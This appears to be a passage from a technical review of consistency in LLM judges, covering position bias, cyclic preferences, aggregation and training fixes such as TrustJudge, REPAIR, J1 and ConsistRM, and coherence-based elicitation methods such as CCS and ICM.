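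Both experiments prompted ordinary models to explain their judgments. The evidence is mixed for current reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models with a thinking mode were more accurate and more consistent under bias tests than their non-thinking counterparts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing the explanation made Qwen3-30B much less stable on hard items, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed as robust or improved.

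Small models trained to imitate a reasoning model were less consistent. In the TrustJudge experiments, the violation rate in sets of four was 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 44.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics weakened the distilled model's ability to judge. The same model also produced more cycles than Llama-3-8B in the triad study.

So not all reasoning judges show the loss of transitivity that Liu and colleagues found, but these results don't establish whether the strongest ones do. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off, or kept it to a minimum in models with built-in reasoning, so their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 may not hold with full reasoning.

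### Near-ties and position

When two responses are about equally good, small influences can decide the verdict. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common then. Near-ties need not be common to explain the measured rates. If a tenth of all triples contained three equally good responses and the judge guessed on those, 2.5% of all triples would be cyclic, which is within the range found in the triad study.

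*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the model JEV against language models on comparisons from political science. JEV's choices were much less stable when it was less certain. When it gave its chosen statement a probability below 50%, swapping the order of the statements changed the winner 36.6% of the time. The rate was 11.5% at 50–70%, 1.4% at 70–85%, and zero above 95% (12,103 pairs). Of 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were cyclic.

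Position bias and near-ties overlap, but they produce different patterns of flips. A judge that guesses on near-ties should pick each position equally often, whereas nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's flips in *BayesJudge* went to the second position. Averaging over both orders removes a constant position effect but leaves near-ties just as close.

### Shifting criteria and real trade-offs

If a judge's criteria change between calls, fixing them in advance should make its judgments more consistent. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. Non-transitive cases fell slightly, from 68 to 64, when the judge answered directly, but rose from 153 to 177 when it also wrote out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the automatic checklists were too coarse and conflicted with the judge's own criteria. Changing criteria remain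 a plausible cause of the inconsistency, but this test does not support that explanation.

A judge can also produce a cycle by weighing several criteria, even if it applies the same ones every time, as a person can. Or it can switch between several consistent rankings, so that each decision follows one of them even if the combined verdicts are cyclic. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes this possibility among its three models of transitive choice.

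*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Under such a ranking, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise can explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

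A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. But this is weak evidence of competing values, because the same happened on factual questions. Describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about which of two US cities has more people took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. The extra rankings more likely describe patterns in its mistakes than competing values.

### Coherence in larger models

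Coherence can improve without a loss term for it. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, fitted a single set of noisy scores to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and reported that larger models chose more coherently. One reason could be that larger models are more accurate, and accuracy limits how incoherent verdicts can be.

The TrustJudge baselines show the same trend among Llama judges with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but Gemma-2 was more consistent with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion.

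*Multiple latent orderings* argues that fewer cycles do not imply a single set of preferences, because choices that look orderly on average can still come from several rankings. In its experiments, one ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's choices on moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, but its choices on jokes required the equivalent of 3.1 rankings. For the smaller and older Gemma 3 12B, one ranking was enough for jokes, but moral dilemmas required about 1.9.

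## Making a judge's verdicts consistent

Developers can try to make a judge's verdicts consistent by combining them afterward or by retraining the judge. Combining verdicts can guarantee a consistent result, but it takes extra calls whenever someone uses the judge. Retraining uses compute only once, but the new judge may still give inconsistent verdicts.

### Averaging over both orders

The simplest repair shows the judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and averages the results. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, write this as

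$$p'_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{AB} + 1 - p_{BA}\big),$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the judge's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The averaged preferences for A and B always add up to 1, so the order can't affect the verdict. This consistency comes entirely from the aggregation and costs one extra call per comparison.

Averaging the probabilities from both orders doesn't restore the strength of a preference. Suppose A is slightly better, an unbiased judge would prefer it with log-odds of 0.5 (62%), and position bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge then prefers A 97% of the time when A comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which is on the correct side of 50% but looks like a tie. If the bias is constant, averaging the log-odds instead would recover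 the original 0.5.

In their AlpacaEval experiments, Xu and colleagues compared averaging with showing each pair once in a random order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased them because it turned so many of that judge's verdicts into ties.

Zheng and colleagues use a strict rule that accepts a winner only if it wins in both orders. This discards more information than averaging the two orders. If the judge gives A 97% in one order and 45% in the other, the strict rule records a tie, while the average is 71% for A.

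Randomizing the order requires no extra calls and is sometimes enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies judges that score responses against a rubric, recommends random shuffling if the only goal is to correlate better with human scores. But even for the least biased judge tested, changing the order within the rubric changed which response came top in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Using the judge's full probabilities

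Wang and colleagues' method, TrustJudge, keeps information that is lost in ordinary grades and verdicts. In one of their examples, a judge asked for a grade from 1 to 5 gives a probability of 62% to grade 3 and 38% to grade 4. The usual procedure records a 3, just as it would if the judge gave grade 3 a probability of 100%. TrustJudge records the expected grade, 3.38. It also has the judge grade on a 100-point scale, then converts the grades back to the original scale.

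With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of pairs on which grades and direct comparisons disagreed from 23.3% to 14.9%. Most of the improvement comes from using the expected grade, since G-Eval, an older method that also weights grades by their probabilities, already reached 15.8%.

For comparisons, TrustJudge adds each outcome's probabilities across both orders. Suppose the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% in one order, and A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10% in the other. The strict rule would record a tie because the winners differ. TrustJudge picks A because its total is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie.

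| Judge | Violation in a set of five, strict rule | Violation in a set of five, TrustJudge | Correct verdicts, strict rule | Correct verdicts, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

The gain in accuracy is partly a result of the scoring. When one response is better, a tie counts as an error, so even breaking ties by coin flip would turn about half of those errors into correct verdicts. TrustJudge can also make the opposite mistake and name a winner between two equally good responses. Wang and colleagues therefore count results within a set tolerance as ties, and recommend a tolerance slightly above zero.

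TrustJudge needs no retraining and no more calls than the strict rule, but it does need the judge's token probabilities. Wang and colleagues collected the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so at most 20 of the 100 possible grades could enter the average. Their prompts also ask for an explanation before the verdict, so the probabilities depend on the explanation the judge wrote and don't reflect the uncertainty about which explanation it would write.

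### Tournaments and Swiss-style matching

Order averaging makes a judge's verdict on two answers independent of the order in which they are shown, but a leaderboard also has to combine comparisons between different models. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline requires the fewest comparisons, but the ranking then depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues instead ran a round-robin tournament, in which each model is compared with every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results.

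With a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena votes was 95.0% for the fixed baseline and 96.4% for the tournament. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, was 82.1% for the fixed baseline and 86.3% for the tournament. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the fixed baseline ordered 17 pairs differently from the human ranking and the tournament ordered 13 differently. Without the length correction, those numbers were 35 and 30. Correcting for length therefore fixed about four times as many pairs as switching to the tournament did.

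The fit can use either the judge's probabilities or only the winner of each comparison. Using probabilities gave a slightly better ranking, but the difference was two pairs of models out of 190.

The tournament takes ten times as many comparisons as the fixed baseline. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues designed a method based on binary search and Swiss-system tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first plays a random opponent. The method then updates the Bradley–Terry scores, matches the new model with the closest-scoring opponent it has not yet met, and repeats until the new model has played $\lceil \log_2 M \rceil$ matches, where $M$ is the number of models already ranked. For 20 ranked models, $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$, so a new model needs 5 matches.

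| Design | Pairs to rank 20 models | Calls per instruction, both orders | Pairs to add another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 | 38 | 1 |
| Swiss-style | 65 | 130 | 5 |
| Round robin | 190 | 380 | 20 |

On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a round robin in both orders takes about 306,000 calls, compared with about 31,000 for the fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues made two calls per order to reduce randomness, which doubles the number of calls. In tests without length correction, the Swiss-style rankings matched human votes almost as well as the round-robin rankings did.

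Swiss-style matching works here partly because each match averages over hundreds of instructions, which removes most cycles. Ranking individual responses is riskier. Liu and colleagues, who also tested judges with negated questions, used judges inside a sorting algorithm that compares only some pairs and infers the rest. Sorting 16 summaries this way takes at most 49 comparisons instead of 120, but one wrong verdict can misplace several summaries. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo (65.6% against 66.3%), but it was more transitive and its sorted rankings were slightly closer to the human ones. Averaging over both orders of each pair improved the rankings from all five judges tested, with the smallest improvement for Llama-3-8B, which was the least sensitive to order.

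A Bradley–Terry fit reduces 190 win rates to 20 scores and leaves out the cyclic part of the verdicts. For example, it can't represent that GPT-4-Turbo ties with GPT-4o but does better than GPT-4o against Claude 3 Opus. A leaderboard that also publishes the table of win rates keeps this information, but the Swiss-style method never collects most of it.

### Juries that estimate each judge's reliability

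Several judges can also vote. Simple averaging gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one, and weighting judges by accuracy normally requires human labels. Qian and colleagues avoid the labels by giving each judge $k$ its own scale $t_k$ in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{t_k}\right).$$

All judges share the scores $s$, and the fit estimates the scores and scales together. If two responses differ by one point, a judge with $t_k = 1$ should prefer the better one 73% of the time, and a judge with $t_k = 4$ should prefer it 56% of the time. When the fit adjusts the scores, it divides each judge's influence by $t_k$, so judges whose probabilities fit the shared ranking poorly have less effect. Doubling every score and every scale leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between scales matter, and the method can't evaluate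 a judge without others to compare it with.

Qian and colleagues used eight open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to rank summaries, and measured the rank correlation with human scores. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave 45.2%, fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave 49.4%, and fitting one with a separate scale for each judge gave 50.5%. Most of the gain over averaging therefore came from imposing a ranking, and about a fifth came from estimating each judge's reliability. On dialogue responses, the corresponding averages were 54.6%, 58.5% and 59.8%.

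The jury was barely better than its best member, Gemma-2-9B, which alone reached 50.4% on the summaries with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. For an article with 16 summaries, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls with one judge and 1,920 with eight. A jury makes more sense when nobody knows which judge is best. The fitted scales can also help identify the best judge, since judges with smaller scales tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.72 between $1/t_k$ and performance).

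The scales were even more closely related to how rarely a judge produced cycles (0.90). Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the jury can preserve it. They also say the method works only with open-weight models because it needs token probabilities, but Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues obtained such probabilities from OpenAI models.

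### Repairing the training comparisons

A judge trained on contradictory comparisons may learn to contradict itself. REPAIR, a method from Liu and colleagues, turns such data into a consistent set before training, without changing the loss function. It scores each response by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the responses by score and generates new comparisons from the ranking.

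Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats D. The rates are 0.33 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D, so A ranks first, B and C tie for second, and D ranks last. REPAIR keeps A's wins over B and D, reverses the comparison between A and C, drops the one between B and C, and adds wins for B and C over D that no annotator recorded. These changes remove noise and add useful data if the cycle was an annotation error, but if the cycle reflected a real trade-off between criteria, they erase it.

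Liu and colleagues tested this on human comparisons of summaries. The original labels were consistent in 98.4% of sets of five, so the team flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%. They then trained Llama-3-8B on either the noisy or the repaired labels. In a separate experiment, they cut the repaired set to the size of the noisy one.

| Experiment | Training data | Agreement with people | Transitive sets of five | Same winner after a swap |
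|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | No training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Main | Noisy, 14,800 comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Main | Repaired, 30,900 comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Equal size | Noisy | 71.3% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Equal size | Repaired | 69.1% | 96.3% | 88.9% |

In the main experiment, the repaired set was twice as large, so the extra data could explain some of the improvement. The equal-size experiment suggests the gain in transitivity doesn't depend on the extra data, but in that experiment agreement with people fell by 2.2 points. Small differences are hard to interpret, because training on noisy labels gave 88.4% consistency after a swap in one experiment and 79.6% in the other. Ordinary training on noisy labels improved transitivity by 10.8 points in the main experiment, about three times as much as the repair added.

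The team created most of the inconsistency by flipping labels at random, so the results show that REPAIR can undo random errors. They are weaker evidence that it can fix contradictions in real data, which may have systematic causes. Ranking by win–loss rate can also lose comparisons that annotators made. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, it ties B and C even though annotators preferred B. Bradley–Terry scores would keep B ahead, but Liu and colleagues warn that these scores can also separate responses that should be tied.

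Consistency between "which is better?" and "which is worse?" did not improve until the team added negated comparisons to the training data. These doubled the set again, to 61,800 comparisons, and raised consistency from 60.8% to 87.9%.

### Filtering out cyclic data

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes contradictory verdicts from the training data without adding new ones. Qwen2.5-Max produced the verdicts by comparing 14 models' responses to each question in both orders. The method represents the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner, or arrows both ways if the winner changed with the order. It then finds groups in which following the arrows can lead from any response to any other, ranks the responses in each group by their number of wins, and deletes the verdicts that contradict this ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

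The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and on the filtered data, and the share of responses that belonged to a non-transitive group fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Both figures look high because the measure is strict. If seven responses are ranked consistently except that the last beats the first, that one result out of 21 puts all seven in a non-transitive group. In a smaller set of tests, deleting 20% of the data at random left the average at about 60%, the same as with the full data, while the filter lowered it to 47%. The improvement therefore depends on which verdicts the filter removes.

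Part of the improvement may come from reducing position bias. When the judge changes its winner after a swap, at most one of its two verdicts can match the ranking, so the filter always deletes at least one. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of removing cycles. Agreement with people rose by 0.6 points, or about four questions out of 650.

The filtering itself takes little compute, but producing the data takes 182 calls to the larger model for each training question, because every pair of the 14 responses is compared in both orders. Like REPAIR, the filter can't distinguish mistakes from real trade-offs.

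### Rewarding verdicts that are correct in both orders

Reinforcement learning can put consistency into the training objective. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which one response was better by construction. They put both orders of each pair in the same batch and rewarded the judge only if it picked the better response both times.

This differs from rewarding each order separately. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of a correct verdict in the two orders, the average separate reward is $(p_1+p_2)/2$, while the expected joint reward is $p_1p_2$ when the verdicts are independent. A judge that is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other has the same average separate reward as one that is right 70% of the time in both, but a lower joint reward (0.45 against 0.49).

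The difference is larger for pairs where the judge can't tell which response is better:

| How the judge guesses | Average reward, each order separately | Average reward, both must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Picks one response and sticks to it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint reward therefore favours stable guesses, even when they are no more accurate. It also uses only one pair of responses at a time, so it reduces cycles only indirectly.

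JudgeBench counts an item as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. On this measure, J1 training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 32.3% to 42.0% and Llama-3.3-70B from 48.6% to 60.0%. EvalPlanner, an earlier method trained on the same pairs, reached 30.2% and 56.6%. It used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of the judge that scores one response at a time, rewarding it when the better response gets the higher score. Its consistency comes from this format. There is no response order to affect the scores, and, as with a reward model, the verdicts can't form a cycle if each response keeps one score.

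Later methods vary the reward. *MJ1* (2026), a judge for text and images, doubles a group of 32 sampled answers to 64 by adding a copy of each with the responses swapped. It also swaps the references to the responses in the judge's written analysis. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a pairwise verdict for agreeing with the reference scores of the two responses, which should make comparisons and grades more consistent with each other.

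*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an option that takes less compute, which is to keep an ordinary reward and randomize the order of the responses during training. The resulting judge was stable under different orders, while the accuracy of another trained judge, RRM-7B, varied between 29.6% and 75.8% on one benchmark depending on the order. Random order removes the advantage of habitually favoring one position, but, as the table shows, it does not penalize the habit when the judge is guessing.

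*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on its own consistency, without human labels. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair of responses, coded as −1 for one response and +1 for the other. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. It then rewards verdicts that match the new label and penalizes those that contradict it. Matching verdicts get a small bonus if their explanations resemble the other explanations.

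On JudgeBench, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for reinforcement learning on labelled data. Training with the label reward alone reached 52.0%, so most of the gain came with the bonus for similar explanations. Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% with the full method, compared with 55.4% with labelled data.

The earlier labels keep training stable but make mistakes harder to correct. In one example, the current verdicts lean slightly towards the first response (−0.2), while the earlier labels favour the second (+0.5). The sum is +0.3, so the label still favours the second response. If the earlier labels were wrong, the judge is penalised for each correct verdict.

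## Coherence without correctness

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes every consistency test. It gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the responses, it picks the shorter answer when asked which is worse, and its verdicts always form a ranking. But if the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs, the judge is right only 55% of the time.

Several remedies for inconsistent judges would not change this judge. Averaging over both orders of the responses has no effect on it, and REPAIR would find no contradictions in its verdicts. J1's reward would penalize it, but only because J1 trains on pairs where the better response is known in advance.

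A less consistent judge can be far more useful. Suppose a judge gets each pair right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, so some of its verdicts form cycles. If it compares all 190 pairs of 20 responses, ranking the responses by number of wins still gives a correlation of about 0.96 with the true order, because most of the errors cancel out.

If the responses have a true ranking, every preference cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. But the absence of cycles doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because they can all follow the same wrong ranking.

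### Why close pairs dominate inconsistency measures

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual consistency measures mostly reflect comparisons that matter little for the final ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the better of two texts 52% of the time if their scores differ by 0.1, and 95% if they differ by 3. A judge that followed the model exactly and compared each pair twice would contradict itself on about 50% of the close pairs and 9% of the distant ones, so frequent reversals on close pairs are compatible with a good judge.

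Errors on pairs of texts far apart in quality do more damage than errors on close pairs because they push scores in a consistent direction. The best text is far only from worse texts, so every far error turns one of its wins into a loss. Errors against its close rivals are fewer and lower its score only slightly. A text in the middle has close rivals on both sides, so errors against them partly cancel. Far errors therefore bring the scores closer together, which makes it easier for noise to reorder them.

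Brocai and Becker checked this with simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges with more errors on far pairs recovered the ranking much less accurately. These differences in accuracy shrank when the judges agreed with the human more often.

They then had six small judge models compare texts from two collections that people had already rated. One was CLEAR, 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The other was ASAP 2.0, 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair it compared in both orders. The table shows the results on CLEAR, where "close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human scores:

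| Judge | Same verdict after a swap, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

The two GPT models were about equally consistent, but mini's ranking was much closer to the teachers'. On the essays, nano was more consistent than mini (79% against 73%), but their rankings were equally good. Gemma-3-4B, the most extreme case, picked the first text in both orders for 78% of the CLEAR pairs, but the 22% left with a usable verdict were enough for a ranking almost as good as nano's.

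Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the rank correlation between consistency and ranking quality was 0.897 for far pairs, 0.245 for close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs. The rank correlation between the share of non-transitive triples and ranking quality was −0.608. Almost none of these triples were preference cycles, and most involved ties. After correction for testing five measures, only the far-pair result was statistically significant.

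Twelve points are too few to conclude that the other measures are useless. Without the correction, the p-values would be about 0.04 for non-transitivity and 0.07 for overall consistency, so a moderate relationship remains plausible. Brocai and Becker acknowledge the limited statistical power but argue that a measure this noisy is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

Finding the far pairs also requires the human ranking that a label-free measure is supposed to replace. Far-pair consistency wouldn't expose the length judge, which is perfectly consistent on far pairs. Close pairs matter more on leaderboards, where the leading models often perform similarly.

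### When consistency tracks agreement with people

Liu and colleagues found a stronger link between consistency and agreement with people. They reworded each judging prompt ten times and measured how often the judge kept its verdict when the order was swapped and how often it agreed with people. For nearly all models and tasks, the wordings that made a judge less sensitive to order also made it agree with people more. The link was weaker for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3-8B, and they suspect that Gemma's verdicts depend less on wording.

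Their published scores for ten models, judging without written reasoning, also allow a comparison between models. The correlations with human agreement work out as follows:

| Task | Same verdict after a swap | Transitive sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Relevance of documents | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Order of events | 0.40 | −0.11 |

Some of the link with order is arithmetic. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict on a share $c$ of pairs and is right on a share $a$ of those. On the remaining pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so its average accuracy is

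$$ca + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c).$$

Raising $c$ from 0.6 to 0.8 raises accuracy from 68% to 74% when $a = 0.8$, but has no effect when $a = 0.5$. Reducing sensitivity to order therefore improves a judge's accuracy only if its stable verdicts are better than chance. Stronger models may also simply do better on both measures.

Transitivity was more closely related to self-agreement, which Liu and colleagues measured by sampling ten verdicts with reasoning and counting how many matched the majority. A transitive judge applies a stable standard, but that standard may be wrong. When judging summaries, Mistral-7B was more transitive than GPT-3.5 (95.1% of sets against 82.5%) but agreed with people less often.

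These findings are compatible with those of Brocai and Becker. Pairwise agreement counts every reversal as half an error, but a ranking can stay largely the same despite many reversals between texts of similar quality.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods use coherence as a substitute for correct labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a language model represents as true, even when its written answers are false. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

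For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS gives the model one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the activation for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the first and that of all the "No" texts from the second, so that the answer word itself is less visible. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each text is true. Training minimizes

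$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2,$$

averaged over questions. The left-hand term makes the probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would accept 0.5 for every statement, so the other term rewards confidence. With both probabilities at 0.5 the loss is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.01.

Averaged over ten datasets and five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When a prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the CCS figures use whichever side scored better.

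Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can have zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, by outputting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. For a symmetrical version of the loss, they also prove that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and any other set of answers. These proofs do not show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training would find it.

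Their experiments show that training can find the wrong property. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer word. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about their sentiment.

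Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and has no consistency term, gave answers similar to those from CCS. This suggests that the consistency term in CCS contributes little and that both methods find the most prominent feature.

Adding more logical conditions might rule out "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate what the model knows. A language model can predict internet text better by representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can be logically consistent too.

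### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer form of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well a pretrained language model can predict each label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ given the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each label affects the scores of the others, so the objective does not split into independent terms for each example.

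ICM starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the language model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Labels from individual people | CCS |
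|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Helpful and harmless answers (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |

ICM also reached about 80% at guessing the gender of blog authors, a task on which people scored 60%. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another reward model graded both assistants, so they could share its biases. On a benchmark with known answers, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM.

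ICM can't recover a standard that isn't salient to the model. When the "correct" choice between two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Labels can also be highly mutually predictable without being informative, since giving every example the same label makes each label easy to predict. On Alpaca, ICM nearly always did this when run without the check for contradictions.

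*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can help. It treats answers as coherent if they have a short description under the pretrained model, and favors such answers to guard against overfitting when there are few labels. Pretraining covers so much data that a short description is often a good guide to new cases, but a popular misconception can have a short description too.

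### Later tests of coherence as a training signal

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's first answers, with contradictions removed, was almost enough to match it. Good results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that mutual predictability helps.

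On TruthfulQA, the contradiction check may have leaked correct answers. It grouped responses to a question by whether their true labels matched, so one obviously false response could reveal the labels of the others. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels would not know when to stop.

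ICM also takes a lot of compute, because the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while a simpler method that feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested that simpler method and CCS, but not ICM itself, on harder data. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing a solution's punctuation or tense had less effect, probably because those differences are less salient to the model. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct,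 nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct labels to check the answers against. A judge trained on its own consistent verdicts, as in ConsistRM, carries the same risk.

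### Causal tests of latents

Like the length judge, sparse autoencoders can be consistent without being correct. If every latent's direction is chosen at random once and reused in every training run, the dictionaries will agree perfectly but contain no information about the language model. Archetypal SAEs had a milder form of this problem, since much of their agreement came from a shared starting point.

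Independent seeds rule out this trick, but a latent that reappears across seeds and fires on every word starting with S may still play no role in how the model spells. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a causal claim requires changing the latent and measuring the effect on the model. Chanin and colleagues did this by switching off the latent for "short".

Such an edit has to separate the latent's effect from the SAE's reconstruction error. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE misses, and the edit changes the latents' strengths from $f$ to $f'$, the model should receive

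$$W_d f' + b_d + e = x + W_d(f' - f).$$

Leaving out $e$ would mix the effect of the edit with damage from poor reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends keeping $e$ but cautions that the edited activation may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

Observational data also may not show how a model will respond to an edit. Suppose a model's output depends on two quantities, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero in all the observed data. The rules $y = a$ and $y = a + 5b$ fit those data equally well but predict different outputs after an edit that changes $b$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the directions covered by the activations in its evaluation data. A score that ranks latents by how well they match a concept therefore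 doesn't show how much an edit will change the output.

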